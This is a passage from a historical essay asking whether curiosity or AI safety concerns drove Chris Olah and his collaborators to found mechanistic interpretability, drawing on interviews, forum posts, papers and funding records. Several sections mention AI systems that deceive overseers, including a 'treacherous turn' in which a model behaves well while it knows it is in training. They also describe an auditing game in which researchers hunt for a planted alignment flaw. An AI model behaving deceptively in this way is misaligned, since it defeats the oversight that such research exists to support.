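By 2021 he also had an altruistic reason to stay in AI. He told Wiblin that factory farming and global poverty really upset him, and that in some ways he wished he could work on those instead, if he thought that was the best thing for him to do. Someone moved only by curiosity would not need to compare AI with poverty in this way. Yet near the end of the same episode he said he wanted to dive into understanding large models: "Really, that's all I want."

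In one of his lighter questions, Wiblin asked Olah what he would do if he changed careers completely and became totally indifferent to improving the world. Olah said he would love to teach mathematics to young children. His answer is only weak evidence that he did interpretability mainly for the good it might do, because the question largely ruled out continuing the same research.

### Did Olah say when he became concerned about safety?

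Wiblin never asked Olah when he first became concerned about AI safety, and Olah did not say. Wiblin came closest to a date when he suggested that Olah had spent eight years contributing to the alignment problem. Olah neither accepted nor corrected this. He replied that he did not have a very confident view of the safety problem and had often been wrong about it.

Olah said he had worked on interpretability for about seven years, on and off. In the other episode, Wiblin described an eight-year journey to make neural networks understandable, and Olah agreed that this had been his biggest project in that time. The eight years therefore date from when Olah began studying neural networks, and anyone who cites them as the length of his commitment to safety is relying on Wiblin's wording.

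Olah said that the police's treatment of his acquaintance in Toronto had given him a low opinion of national security agencies. He slowly gained more sympathy for their concerns, especially as he thought more about existential risk, biological threats "and even AI". This implies that he took these dangers more seriously over time, but it does not show whether he was already worried about AI when he began studying neural networks.

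### Why did he leave Google for OpenAI?

Olah told 80,000 Hours that he made his 2018 move because he wanted to build a group around his "very idiosyncratic" vision of interpretability research and to share unfinished results. He did not mention safety when explaining the move. He said that his manager and Jeff Dean had both been very supportive.

He didn't explain why he chose OpenAI in particular, and he didn't mention Amodei or Christiano, who were already doing safety research there. Their presence could have attracted him because they were his friends, because he was worried about AI, or both.

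On the podcast, Olah didn't say that safety was his main reason for moving to OpenAI. The omission is some evidence that it wasn't, but not strong evidence, because he covered the move in only a few sentences. Wiblin had asked him to summarize the rest of his time at Google and everything since, and Olah thought this part of his career was less unusual and so less interesting. By November 2019 auditing was one of his team's main lines of research, so safety became part of the group's work within about two years, whatever his reason for moving.

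Olah described his next move, to Anthropic, very differently. When Wiblin asked about the company, Olah said that safety was "sort of the reason we exist". He argued that the largest models behaved differently from smaller ones, and that safety researchers without close access to them worked one to three years behind. He wanted to do safety research alongside the people building the models so that the research would not always lag behind.

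Olah talked more about safety in 2021 than in 2018 partly because of the questions he was asked, so the difference doesn't by itself show that safety had come to matter much more to him. Wiblin asked specifically how Anthropic would contribute to AI safety, and later pressed him on whether the company might make matters worse. Olah also used the interview to advertise jobs at Anthropic.

### Amodei's 2025 history of the field

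*The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei's 2025 essay, recounts the history of the field but does not say why Olah took up interpretability. Amodei is well placed to say, because he has known Olah since at least 2013 and has worked with him at three companies.

In his 2025 essay, Dario Amodei explained why interpretability mattered at that time, and he never claimed that the dangers of AI had led Chris Olah to begin working on it. The essay's order could easily give readers that impression. Amodei first described the dangers of opaque AI, including systems that might deceive people or seek power. "For all of the reasons described above," he wrote, working out what models are thinking seems a task of overriding importance. He then introduced Olah as one of the first people to attempt it systematically.

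The omission is slight evidence against the safety-first reading. Amodei was trying to persuade people to work on interpretability because AI was dangerous, and it would have helped his case to say that a founder had seen the danger from the start. He thanked Olah for comments on a draft, so Olah could have suggested adding this if it was true. Still, Amodei kept his history brief and may have left out personal motives for lack of space.

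The first clear decision in Olah's history that could have been about safety came in 2021, when, by his account, the founders of Anthropic made interpretability central to the company's direction. He had been studying neural networks for about seven years by then.

Amodei also admitted that progress on features and circuits, though "scientifically impressive", did not directly show how to use interpretability to reduce the risks. One would expect this if the methods came out of basic science and people looked for safety uses afterwards, but researchers who had wanted to prevent disasters all along might have ended up in the same position, because understanding networks turned out to be hard.

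Two passages in the essay suggest that Olah's priorities in 2019 were more than an attempt to please readers of a safety forum. Anthropic had recently run an experiment in which one team deliberately gave a model an alignment problem and several other teams tried to find it. Multiple teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. The experiment was essentially a larger version of the auditing game that Olah's group had played at OpenAI.

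Amodei was more cautious about feedback than Olah had been, and thought developers should be very hesitant to train important models on what interpretability tools revealed. Satyanarayan and Olah had warned in 2018 that such training could backfire, and Amodei added that the tools would no longer provide an independent check. So auditing, which Olah had ranked first in 2019, was still a central aim six years later. People rarely develop a safety argument for that long if they add it only for appearances.

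### Public statements from 2024 to 2026

In recent coverage, journalists and hosts have often described the purpose of Olah's work more strongly than he has. The 2024 TIME profile *Chris Olah* gave safety as the field's purpose, but in it Olah said only that if people could really understand these systems, they might be able to tell when models were actually safe and when they "just appear safe".

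That November, Lex Fridman introduced Olah's field on his podcast as a very promising way to keep future superintelligent systems safe (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*). For example, researchers might detect from a network's internal activity that it was trying to deceive someone.

Fortune (2026) profiled Olah in June 2026 in connection with Pope Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, which called for vigilance in developing AI. The magazine observed that Olah's comments broadly matched Anthropic's mission and its emphasis on safety. A co-founder's public comments would probably match his company's mission whatever first drew him to the subject.

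Olah has no obvious reason to hide a concern with safety now, and Anthropic benefits when people associate him with safety. His recent statements are therefore reliable enough evidence of what he hopes interpretability will achieve, but they are almost no evidence of his motives in 2014.

### Which came first?

The best testimony about which of Olah's motives came first is still Amodei's remark at the June 2016 workshop that he and nearly all his co-authors had become interested in safety through working with deep neural networks. He said this about three years after Olah had taken up the subject, and long before either of them had co-founded a company and begun telling its history.

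Olah's recollection in 2021 fits that order, since he remembered fascination with a question about neural networks and no fear of what they might do. The two accounts are not fully independent, because close friends who have worked together for years may come to tell the same story. But they spoke five years apart to different audiences. Amodei was addressing people who had come to discuss safety, so it would have suited him to say that concern about safety had brought the group to machine learning, but he said nearly the opposite.

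Olah was already concerned about safety when he took up circuits, and his own explanations of the work include both research and safety motives. He set up the group to pursue a particular vision of research, and he later said he had made the work rigorous partly so that people would take interpretability seriously as an approach to safety. He has not said which reason mattered more.

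## Did their collaborators and predecessors share a concern with safety?

In a 2019 comment on Hubinger's forum post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah warned that he was giving only one point of view within a separate intellectual community "loosely clustered around Distill". He said some members would disagree with him, especially about safety and strategy. He credited this community, more than himself, with any ideas in the post that seemed new to safety researchers, and said his thinking owed a great deal to his team at OpenAI and to friends at other institutions.

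Olah knew these people well, and his readers would probably have been glad to hear that the whole group shared their concern. But he didn't say who disagreed with him or what they disagreed about. A colleague might have thought AI dangerous and still doubted Olah's plan for making it safe. His comment therefore shows that the group had no common position on safety, but the others may still have cared about it.

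In the same discussion, Olah gave a motive that his colleagues could have shared whatever they thought about AI risk. When another commenter described Olah's optimism about understanding neural networks, he agreed, but wrote, "if I'm honest, I'm probably more motivated by aesthetics than optimism". He had been obsessed with the insides of networks for almost seven years and found the partial answers "tantalizingly beautiful". He was comparing beauty with the expectation of success, not with safety, but he still gave beauty as a motive when writing on a safety forum.

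### A journal for explanations

Olah and Carter were *Distill*'s founding editors. When they launched the journal in March 2017, they complained that machine learning had no venue for interactive diagrams and similar work. They said many significant contributions did not count as "real academic contributions", so the people who made them lacked academic support.

Two days later, *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017) set out the thinking behind the journal. Olah and Carter compared learning a research field to climbing a mountain that each generation makes taller by adding new results. People take pride in the climb, they argued, but much of it is unnecessary because researchers rarely go back to explain old ideas well. They called this backlog research debt, after the "technical debt" that programmers build up by writing messy code in a hurry.

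The argument is that in a field of *N* people who all want to follow each other's work, each person has to explain their own ideas once but understand everyone else's. The effort per person is roughly *a* + *bN*, where *a* is the effort of explaining and *b* is the effort of understanding one colleague. Better explanations increase *a* but reduce *b*, which is worthwhile in a large field. If nobody makes that extra effort, people cope by specializing, and the field fragments. Olah's average blog post had more than 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second would save about 30 hours in total.

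This argument does not depend on AI being dangerous, and it would apply equally to mathematics, the essay's main example. Olah also had a professional reason to want such a journal. He told 80,000 Hours that many of his early contributions to machine learning were helpful illustrations of complicated ideas, and that for a while he may have been the best person in the world at combining machine learning with drawing.

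*Distill* published five papers in 2017, according to ML Anthology's *Distill 2017*. Only "Feature Visualization" studied what goes on inside trained networks. The others were the essay on research debt, an essay on using AI to extend human thought, and explanations of two standard techniques for training networks.

The community was small. In an August 2018 update, *Distill*'s editors (2018) counted 12 papers since the journal's launch and noted that social ties often created conflicts of interest, so they had to keep finding independent editors. They thought the journal's main service was "legitimizing non-traditional research artifacts". They also planned to expand slowly into other disciplines, which suggests that *Distill* did not exist chiefly to make AI safe.

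*Distill*'s home page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, mentions safety once. One of its five arguments for the journal is that machine learning needs more transparency, "so we can understand and safely control how they work". The page is undated and was updated after the journal stopped in 2021, but this passage describes what *Distill* "will provide", so it probably dates from around the launch. If so, safety in the broad sense was a minor part of the journal's public case from early on.

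When the editors suspended publication in July 2021, they explained again why the journal had existed. Distill (2021), which Olah and Cammarata drafted with two others, was meant to be a candid final account. It says they had hoped a journal would bring explanations and visualizations into the normal system of academic rewards, but no longer believed this had worked. Their account of the founding doesn't mention safety, although Olah had by then helped to start Anthropic. This is further evidence that the safety purpose Hubinger described in 2019 came later.

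### Mordvintsev and Tyka

Alexander Mordvintsev discovered the DeepDream technique, so his reasons matter as much as Olah's in explaining how feature visualization began. The historian of science Arthur I. Miller, who interviewed him for a book on art made with computers, writes in *DeepDream* that Mordvintsev had worked on marine-training simulators, including computer models of coral reefs, before Google hired him in Zurich. Google put him on its SafeSearch team, which kept spam and pornography out of search results and was unrelated to AI safety.

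At Google, Mordvintsev became obsessed with why image-recognition networks worked at all. He studied the question outside his official duties, as Google let engineers spend up to a fifth of their time on other projects. An Oxford group had already tried to reconstruct a picture from the information that one layer of a network retained about it. Mordvintsev instead changed the picture to strengthen whatever the layer had detected. "Whatever you see there, I want more of it," he told Miller. His first picture, of a cat, gained extra eyes and dog-like features, because the network had learned so many breeds of dog.

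Mordvintsev gave a slightly different account to Bailey (2019), in *DeepDream Creator Unveils Very First Images After Three Years*. In Miller's version, he woke just after midnight on 18 May 2015, checked the flat for an intruder and suddenly saw how to explore a network layer by layer. In Bailey's, he woke from a nightmare and at two in the morning tried to make a network add realistic detail to a photograph, an experiment he had had in mind for some time. One of the images Bailey published is dated 16 May, two days before the night Miller describes.

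The first experiment may therefore have been an attempt at image enhancement that turned out to reveal something about networks. Mordvintsev also told Bailey that "it all started as research for me" and that he had wanted to understand more deeply how things worked, but after three years still didn't think he did. He doesn't mention any danger from AI in either account. Both interviewers were mainly interested in art, so he had little reason to bring it up, but curiosity about vision and networks explains everything he describes.

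His later interests also lay outside safety. By the time he spoke to Bailey, he considered himself an artist and worked in a duo with his wife, Iana. A 2021 biography from SIGGRAPH, a computer-graphics conference, describes him as a researcher and artist working with machine perception, self-organization and artificial life.

Olah depended on Mordvintsev's discovery of DeepDream more than their shared byline suggests. In his 2019 comments on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah recalled that his first three or so years of trying to understand networks involved many false starts. His examples were visualizing very small networks and focusing on dimensionality reduction, the subjects of his 2014 and 2015 blog posts. DeepDream excited him, but he needed about two more years to work out how to use it as a scientific tool. So even if Olah had been worried about AI since 2013, the technique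 that made his later research possible came from Mordvintsev, who seems to have had other motives.

Mike Tyka, the third author of the DeepDream post, has publicly criticized the fear that AI will take over the world. He has a doctorate in biophysics, worked at Google on maps of the neurons in fly and mouse brains, and makes sculptures of protein molecules. In *Exploring the Intersection of Art and Machine Intelligence*, Tyka (2016) described DeepDream as a way to understand neural networks and said it also produced "strange, wonderful and oddly compelling images". The piece announced an exhibition of 29 works made with neural networks and a symposium for artists and researchers. It appeared in February 2016, four months before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

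Five years after that, an interviewer asked Tyka about robots in films. He replied that worrying about AI one day taking over the world distracts people from "the problems that are happening right now", such as job losses and biased decisions by algorithms (Jankevics (2021), in *Synthetic Neuron Creation*). He took such problems seriously. In 2017 he had made a series of portraits of nonexistent people in response to the fake accounts that spread propaganda during the 2016 US election.

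Tyka was answering a question about Hollywood, and he may have thought differently in 2015. But he thought the public discussion of catastrophic risk was unhelpful, which makes it hard to say that the people behind DeepDream shared a concern with that risk.

### Carter and Nielsen

Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen wanted AI to help people think. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (2017), they distinguished two views of what computers are for. In one, people give a machine a problem and receive an answer, as if consulting an oracle. In the other, which they traced to the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart, computers give people new ways to think, as writing and algebra did.

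Their main example was a tool for designing typefaces. A 64-by-64-pixel picture of a letter needs 4,096 numbers, but a network trained on more than 50,000 fonts could describe one with only 40. To find how the network represented boldness, the tool averaged the 40 numbers over several bold fonts and subtracted the average over several ordinary ones. Adding the difference to any other font made it bolder. The network had also learned some of the principles designers use. For instance, as the letter A grew heavier, the network lowered the crossbar, which kept the enclosed space open. A user could absorb such principles by working with the tool and begin to think with them.

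Carter and Nielsen's essay comes closest to discussing safety in a short passage on bias. In some models, the method for making a face smile also makes it look more feminine, because women smiled more often than men in the training photographs. Carter and Nielsen wrote that finding such errors takes careful auditing, and that nobody yet knew how to make an audit exhaustive. Auditing was a side issue in their essay, but two years later Olah ranked it first among the uses of interpretability.

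Carter and Nielsen also considered a future in which machines surpass people at most or all intellectual tasks. They argued that extending human thought would still be worthwhile then, just as people enjoy learning chess although computers play it better. They did not discuss whether such machines might be dangerous. This omission is more informative than silence about safety in an article on image classifiers, because they were already discussing very capable AI. They had also heard from someone who worked on the risks, Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy, whom they thanked for his comments.

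The essay also shows how Carter and Nielsen could have influenced the idea of microscope AI. In 2017 they wanted people to learn from what a network knows in order to expand the range of human thought. Two years later, Hubinger's post presented this kind of learning as a way to avoid building dangerous agents. Olah, or the people he talked to, had found a safety use for an idea that began in interface design.

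Nielsen wrote the essay's text and Carter made most of its interactive diagrams, but they developed the ideas together, so the essay is reasonable evidence of what interested them both. Carter doesn't give his view of the risks of advanced AI in the essay or in the activation atlas articles he led.

Nielsen has written much more about himself. He is relevant partly because Olah came to neural networks through his Toronto seminar. When Nielsen announced *Distill* for the start-up investor Y Combinator in 2017, he wrote that he was especially excited about its connections to "intelligence augmentation, and to humane AI", but he didn't explain what he meant by "humane AI". In *Brief remarks on some of my creative interests*, Nielsen (2023) wrote that the question of how to accelerate science and technology was at the heart of nearly all his creative work.

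Nielsen began to think seriously about catastrophic risk in 2023. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (Nielsen 2023), he recalled that earlier that year he had set aside a few weeks to work out what he thought about it, but had needed several months. He may have worried about the subject before, but this account makes it unlikely that he had been acting on a settled view since 2013. His conclusions also differed from those of many safety researchers. By 2025 he was arguing that much work on AI alignment speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities (Nielsen 2025, *ASI existential risk*).

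### Schubert, Goh and Cammarata

The motives of the three collaborators who worked most closely with Olah at OpenAI are harder to judge, because most of the relevant texts are joint work. Ludwig Schubert co-wrote OpenAI's 2019 announcement of activation atlases, which called the project "safety-relevant research". It is unclear whether safety was his own reason for the work or one that he, Olah and OpenAI thought suitable for the company's blog.

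Gabriel Goh's first article for *Distill*, in 2017, was about momentum, a standard technique for speeding up training. *Distill*'s editors admired it for showing the intuition behind the mathematics. By November 2019 he was answering questions on the AI Alignment Forum as a member of Olah's team. When a commenter doubted that anyone could translate a network faithfully into readable code, Goh replied that the translated version should replace the original with no loss of accuracy. He said researchers could round off some weights or delete those that made no difference, but his team did not want a mere approximation.

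This demanding goal would suit someone who wanted to check a dangerous system for hidden faults or, equally, someone who wanted to know exactly how vision works. Goh explained the team's goal but not his own reasons for pursuing it.

According to Olah, Nick Cammarata coined the term "microscope AI". Hubinger used it for a proposed route to safer AI, so Cammarata had probably taken part in conversations about safety by 2019. But the term would also fit the kind of thinking tool Carter and Nielsen had in mind, and Olah did not say what Cammarata was discussing when he coined it.

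Readers at the time had the same difficulty. Ben Pace, who helped run the forum, commented on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* that he didn't have a good understanding of why the Clarity team thought AI would go badly by default, or whether they thought so at all. He invited Olah or anyone working with him to explain how interpretability would remove the danger. No reply from the team appears under his comment. The team may have been busy, but a well-informed reader looking for its members' views on AI risk could not find them.

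By late 2019, all three had a connection with safety through their work. That doesn't show that safety motivated them, since people often join a project because the problem is interesting or they like the people. The evidence that "the founders" worried about AI safety is mainly about Olah, with some for Schubert and Cammarata and none for Mordvintsev. Tyka's 2021 remarks count against including him.

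### Others who looked inside networks

People outside this group were also studying the inner workings of neural networks in the same years. Barez and colleagues credit Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus with early methods for showing what AlexNet's layers had learned, from edges in the first layers to increasingly complex patterns in later ones. Andrej Karpathy and colleagues in 2015, and Jiwei Li and colleagues soon after, examined single neurons in networks that process text and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or negation. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites visualization papers including one from 2015 by Jason Yosinski and colleagues.

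The groups overlapped a little. When OpenAI announced its support for *Distill*, it said that "Andrej" would join the journal's steering committee. "Andrej" was almost certainly Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI at the time.

Barez and colleagues describe what these researchers did and found, but not why, so we can't tell from the survey whether any of them worried about AI. Older research offers a clearer comparison, because several of Olah's early projects closely resemble work done long before he took up the subject.

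In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied which functions certain simple networks could represent. Olah's 2014 proof about the disc and the ring answered a question of the same kind. Barez and colleagues say that concerns about AI safety did not motivate Minsky and Papert's work. In 1991, Jeffrey Elman used a form of dimensionality reduction to follow a network's internal state as it read a sentence word by word. Olah's 2015 maps of sentences inside a translation network resemble Elman's analysis. In 1992, Lee Giles and colleagues turned networks that process sequences into finite-state automata, simple machines that follow explicit rules. Barez and colleagues compare recent research on circuits in language models to that work.

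The methods alone are therefore no evidence of a safety motive, since people could arrive at much the same ones because they were curious about what a network can compute or how it represents a sentence, or because they wanted to build better models. In 2018, Olah asked a number of machine learning researchers he respected what would make them care about interpretability. Almost all of them said they wanted it to give them practical steps for improving their models.

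Olah could offer them few such steps. He wrote in 2019 that his team had once concluded, after much thought, that adding neurons in a particular place in InceptionV1 might improve how it handled three-dimensional curves. Someone else had added layers at random, tried a dozen other changes and got much better results. If Olah had mainly wanted better models or his colleagues' approval, he would have had good reason to give up. His persistence suggests that he had another motive, but curiosity and concern about safety would explain it equally well.

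## Did safety become a stronger motive as the field grew after 2020?

The name "mechanistic interpretability" came out of Olah's trouble with sceptical colleagues. In two 2024 social-media posts quoted by Saphra and Wiegreffe, he recalled a walk with a senior colleague shortly before he left Google Brain in 2018. This was apparently the colleague who had told him that all interpretability was "bullshit". Olah explained that saliency maps, then the best-known interpretability method, had put the colleague off the whole subject.

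### A name for circuits

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that mattered most to a network's answer. In a common version, a researcher calculates how much the score for "dog" would change if each pixel changed slightly, then highlights the pixels with the largest effect. The map might show that the network relied on the ears, but not how it recognised them or got from ears to "dog". Saphra and Wiegreffe cite seven papers from 2016 to 2020 as signs of growing doubt about the method.

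Circuits researchers try to answer those further questions by examining the weights. Olah said he used the new name when he started his team at OpenAI, to describe the goal of understanding how a network's weights "map to algorithms". He wanted people who had given up on saliency maps to see that he was doing something different and "be willing to give it a second look". The name did not appear in public until the circuits articles, which began in 2020.

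This is a technical reason, and Olah gave it when a safety reason would have suited his employer better. But it explains only the choice of name, and a researcher who hoped to make AI safe would also have needed colleagues to take the work seriously. What happened to the name after 2020 is better evidence that safety became a stronger motive later.

### The people who joined

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, helped draw many researchers from images to text, and the circuits researchers made the same move in 2021. Specialists in language processing had been studying the internals of language models since at least 2016 and had run a popular workshop on the subject since 2018. The circuits researchers did not engage with these specialists when they entered the field, although the two groups had similar questions and methods.

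Saphra and Wiegreffe, who come from the older community, say the newcomers differed from it mainly in culture. The newcomers came from outside natural language processing or outside machine learning, often because they believed that language models threatened human existence and that understanding the models better could reduce the danger. Until mid-2023, they shared most of their results on blogs, forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, and chat servers, and at invitation-only workshops.

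Some members of the alignment community argued against publishing interpretability research, because it might help people build dangerous AI sooner. This is better evidence of motive than a mention of safety in a paper's introduction, because researchers who want jobs or admiration have good reason to publish. Those who recommend withholding results are probably worried about the harm the results could cause.

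The language specialists complained on social media that the newcomers kept rediscovering old results. Many of them later adopted the name "mechanistic interpretability" too, partly because it attracted students, grants and attention. The term can now mean a search for causal mechanisms, any study of a model's internals, the work of one community, or interpretability research in general. Jacob Andreas, a language researcher, wrote in 2024 that the distinction seemed to depend mainly on the authors' social network.

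That ambiguity affects how much the history can prove, because Saphra and Wiegreffe assigned papers to communities by how their lead authors had entered the field. They counted an author as mechanistic if that person had entered through the mechanistic community or the alignment community associated with it. Someone who studied the same circuits after a doctorate in linguistics would count as a language specialist. So it is partly true by definition that the mechanistic community came from people concerned about alignment. Saphra and Wiegreffe also give no survey or count of the newcomers' reasons.

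Still, their general picture is credible. In 2024, Neel Nanda, a prominent newcomer, saw people who didn't seem to be effective altruists using the term. He wrote that he was happy the field was growing "outside of the EA bubble", which implies that much of it had been inside.

Curiosity remained a motive as the field grew. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that researchers in both communities want to satisfy their curiosity, act responsibly and improve their tools. In a review of open problems, Michaud, Casper and colleagues (2025) promise both greater assurance about how AI systems will behave and progress on "exciting scientific questions about the nature of intelligence".

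Later writers sometimes simplify this. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, cite Saphra and Wiegreffe when they describe the two communities as "united by the same goal: AI safety". Saphra and Wiegreffe had made a weaker claim, and had described catastrophe as an additional concern for many mechanistic researchers. Someone who read only the later review could easily conclude that everyone in interpretability had always worked on safety.

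### Anthropic and its investors

Funding and jobs changed as quickly as the membership. At least nine other OpenAI employees joined Dario and Daniela Amodei at Anthropic, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). Olah brought the circuits research with him.

When Anthropic announced its first $124 million in funding in 2021, it said its main research aims included making large models more reliable, developing tools to make them more interpretable, and making better use of human feedback. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early donor to research on AI risk, led the investment. Other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants; the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a foundation; and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google.

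Anthropic's next round of investment, in 2022, was much larger, at $580 million according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. Anthropic, which by then had about 40 people, said that Sam Bankman-Fried led the round. He ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was then one of the biggest donors to effective altruist causes. His colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh also invested, as did Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Anthropic had made interpretability central to its plans, and within about a year it had raised roughly $700 million in two rounds, both led by people known for their concern about AI risk or their support for effective altruism.

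These investments are strong evidence that interpretability now had backers who cared about AI safety, but weaker evidence of Olah's motives. The money went to a whole company, most of which did not work on interpretability, and investors also hope for a return. It arrived after Olah had decided to leave OpenAI, so at most the prospect of funding could have influenced him.

### Grants and training

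Open Philanthropy's attitude to interpretability changed too. In 2017 its staff said that more interpretable systems were not a major consideration in their support for the Distill Prize. On 28 October 2021 Asya Bergal, posting as abergal (2021), published *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*, which requested research proposals in four directions: interpretability, measuring risks, improving human feedback and making AI truthful.

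Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* makes clear that its staff were worried about systems more capable than people that acquire undesirable objectives and seek power to pursue them. People might then lose "most or all influence over the future".

Saphra and Wiegreffe write that effective altruist charities have given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability, but they do not break the figure down. One traceable grant is Open Philanthropy's $70,000 to Nanda for independent research, which its staff classed as work on the risks of advanced AI.

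Since 2021, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS) has also trained newcomers, and it has been an important way into interpretability for people without a background in machine learning. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity, has supported it. Olah, by contrast, had come to neural networks through Nielsen's seminar.

This kind of selection can change a field's motives quickly. A programme advertised as training in AI alignment attracts people who already care about alignment, and a funder concerned with catastrophe prefers applicants who share that concern. Some applicants probably learned to stress safety because it helped them get in. Either way, anyone who joined through these routes had heard the safety argument before doing any research.

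### A newcomer's reasons

Nanda is the best-documented example. He finished a mathematics degree at Cambridge in 2020, after summers working in quantitative finance. 80,000 Hours, whose advisers he consulted, reports that he had been reading about AI catastrophe for years and wanted to help prevent it, but wasn't sure he wanted to make a career of it. He spent a year on internships at the Future of Humanity Institute, DeepMind and an AI safety centre at Berkeley, then accepted an offer to work under Olah at Anthropic.

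That year he became convinced that the danger was pressing. He was sceptical of longtermism, the view that people should give great weight to the distant future, but thought that reducing the risk could save people alive today.

80,000 Hours presents Neel Nanda's career as a success of its free advice, so it has some reason to emphasize the role of safety. But Nanda himself, in *About Me*, calls reducing existential risk from AI the main goal of his work and says he considers himself part of the effective altruism and rationality communities.

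He enjoyed the research too. He later thought he had been right to join Anthropic but for the wrong reasons, because he had given too little weight to finding mechanistic interpretability much more exciting than other kinds of machine learning. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he recalled hearing that nobody could understand neural networks, which he found "extremely depressing". Then he discovered Olah's research on image models, including neurons that detected curves, and began to think people might be able to understand these systems completely.

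One of his own projects shows the appeal. He studied the weights of a small network that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 plus 5 makes 2. He found that the network used an unexpectedly elegant method based on waves and trigonometry. He described his outlook in those years as a "mission of basic science" that would probably fall short but was worth attempting because complete success would matter so much.

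Nanda therefore had both motives that people attribute to Olah, but he developed them in a different order. He read about AI risk first and chose interpretability after looking at several ways to reduce that risk. The best evidence suggests that Olah was first fascinated by neural networks and became concerned about safety while working on them.

Nanda stayed at Anthropic for only a few months, then worked independently before joining DeepMind in 2022. He now runs its mechanistic interpretability team and mentors researchers through MATS. His history can't show what most newcomers wanted, because he is only one person and unusually prominent. It does show how most people in the field could come to put safety first even though its most admired early work was done by someone who may not have.

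### How the stated reasons changed

The research papers changed along with the community. In December 2021, Olah's new group at Anthropic published *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the first major paper in a series on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. It opens by saying that language models are coming into wide use and that, as they grow, they have more scope for unexpected and sometimes harmful behaviour. It adds that developers and users may still be discovering what a model can do years after its training.

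It then proposes mechanistic interpretability as one remedy, comparing it to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. If this worked for transformers, it might explain existing safety problems, reveal new ones, and perhaps help in "anticipating the safety problems of powerful future models that have not yet been built".

Twenty-one months earlier, "Zoom In" had introduced the previous series by comparing circuits to cells under a microscope. The research had changed much less than the way it was introduced. A well-known result of the new series was the induction head, a component that helps a language model continue patterns. When the model has read "ABABA", the induction head locates an earlier A and the B that followed it, which helps the model predict another B. This is the same kind of finding as the dog-head circuit, and it would have fitted just as well into a paper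 that compared neural networks to living things.

Researchers also used the comparison with source code for more than one purpose. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace it to a 2015 blog post in which Olah likened neural networks to a style of computer programming. In the 2021 interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he used a similar comparison to explain his curiosity, saying that if someone had a mysterious program with the abilities of these networks, everybody "would be rushing" to reverse-engineer it. By the end of 2021, the comparison was part of an argument about safety.

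Olah wrote the interpretability section of Open Philanthropy's request, and he went further on safety there than in any of his *Distill* articles. He returned to his worry about problems that nobody thinks to test for. In the extreme case, a model might make a "treacherous turn", behaving well during training because it understands that it is in training, and pursuing other goals once it knows that training is over. A footnote quotes Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on the danger of judging such a system by how it behaves while being watched.

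He wanted researchers to analyze networks so thoroughly that auditors could catch problems of this kind, as programmers catch mistakes by reading code. In his hypothetical example of a great success, researchers find that a model does all its social reasoning in 0.1% of its neurons. They would then know where to look if the model were trying to mislead people.

### A new motive or a new willingness to state it?

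Safety became a stronger motive in the field as a whole after 2020, when many more of its members, funders and papers gave it as a reason for the work. This doesn't mean that any of the founders changed their minds.

One reason is that the field's membership changed. If two of six founders put safety first, and 70 of the 94 people who join later do too, the proportion rises from a third to 72% without anyone changing their mind. The real numbers are unknown, but the field did grow on this scale. One estimate, from Wiblin's interview with Nanda, is that it went from a handful of people to potentially hundreds in five years.

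Almost entirely different people wrote the later papers. Saphra and Wiegreffe's bibliography lists 27 authors for a 2022 paper in Anthropic's series, and Olah is the only one who also worked on "Zoom In". The 2021 paper on transformers lists Nelson Elhage, Nanda and Catherine Olsson first. Satyanarayan and Olah had thanked Olsson in 2018 for discussing interpretability and safety. The safety argument at the start of the 2021 paper could come from its new authors as much as from Olah, and it isn't evidence of what motivated Cammarata, Goh or Carter.

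People nevertheless infer the founders' motives from the 2021 paper. For example, the LessWrong contributor testingthewaters quoted its opening in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (November 2026) when considering "the original motivations for interpretability". When the 2021 paper appeared, Olah had already been writing about the insides of neural networks for more than seven years.

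A mention of safety in an Anthropic paper is also weak evidence of growing concern, because Anthropic calls itself a safety company and its researchers have a reason to mention safety whatever they feel about it. Suppose that a researcher there whose concern had grown would mention safety in 95% of papers, and one whose concern had stayed the same would do so in 90%. A reader who first thought the two equally likely should raise the chance of growing concern only from 50% to about 51% after seeing safety mentioned in a paper.

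Private letters or notes from before the public change would best show whether researchers had a new motive or were more willing to state an old one. If those records already discussed the danger, the researchers had become more candid. For Olah, the 2018 passage on human feedback and the 2019 forum post partly fill this gap, since both came before Anthropic existed. The "treacherous turn" of 2021 was a more dramatic version of a worry he had helped to publish in 2018, that a model might learn to fool its inspectors. His concern therefore began before 2021, though it could have grown that year.

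He may also have been more concerned than his earlier papers suggested. In the request for proposals he wrote that "we see bias as a proxy for a much broader class of safety concerns", and that researchers could study bias in existing models. The 2018 and 2019 texts that mention bias might therefore have reflected broader safety concerns. But he wrote this in 2021 for readers who wanted to hear about larger dangers, and he might not have put it that way earlier.

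Two texts by the same person for the same readers, one from before 2021 and one from after, would also help. Olah's conference slides of 2020 and his section of the request come fairly close, because in both he challenged researchers to understand one neural network completely. He did not connect this goal with safety in the slides, but in the request he hoped that reaching it would make society more willing to invest in reverse-engineering networks to catch dangerous faults. Since his audience had changed and his research goal hardly had, the comparison favours a new willingness to speak about safety, at least for this goal.

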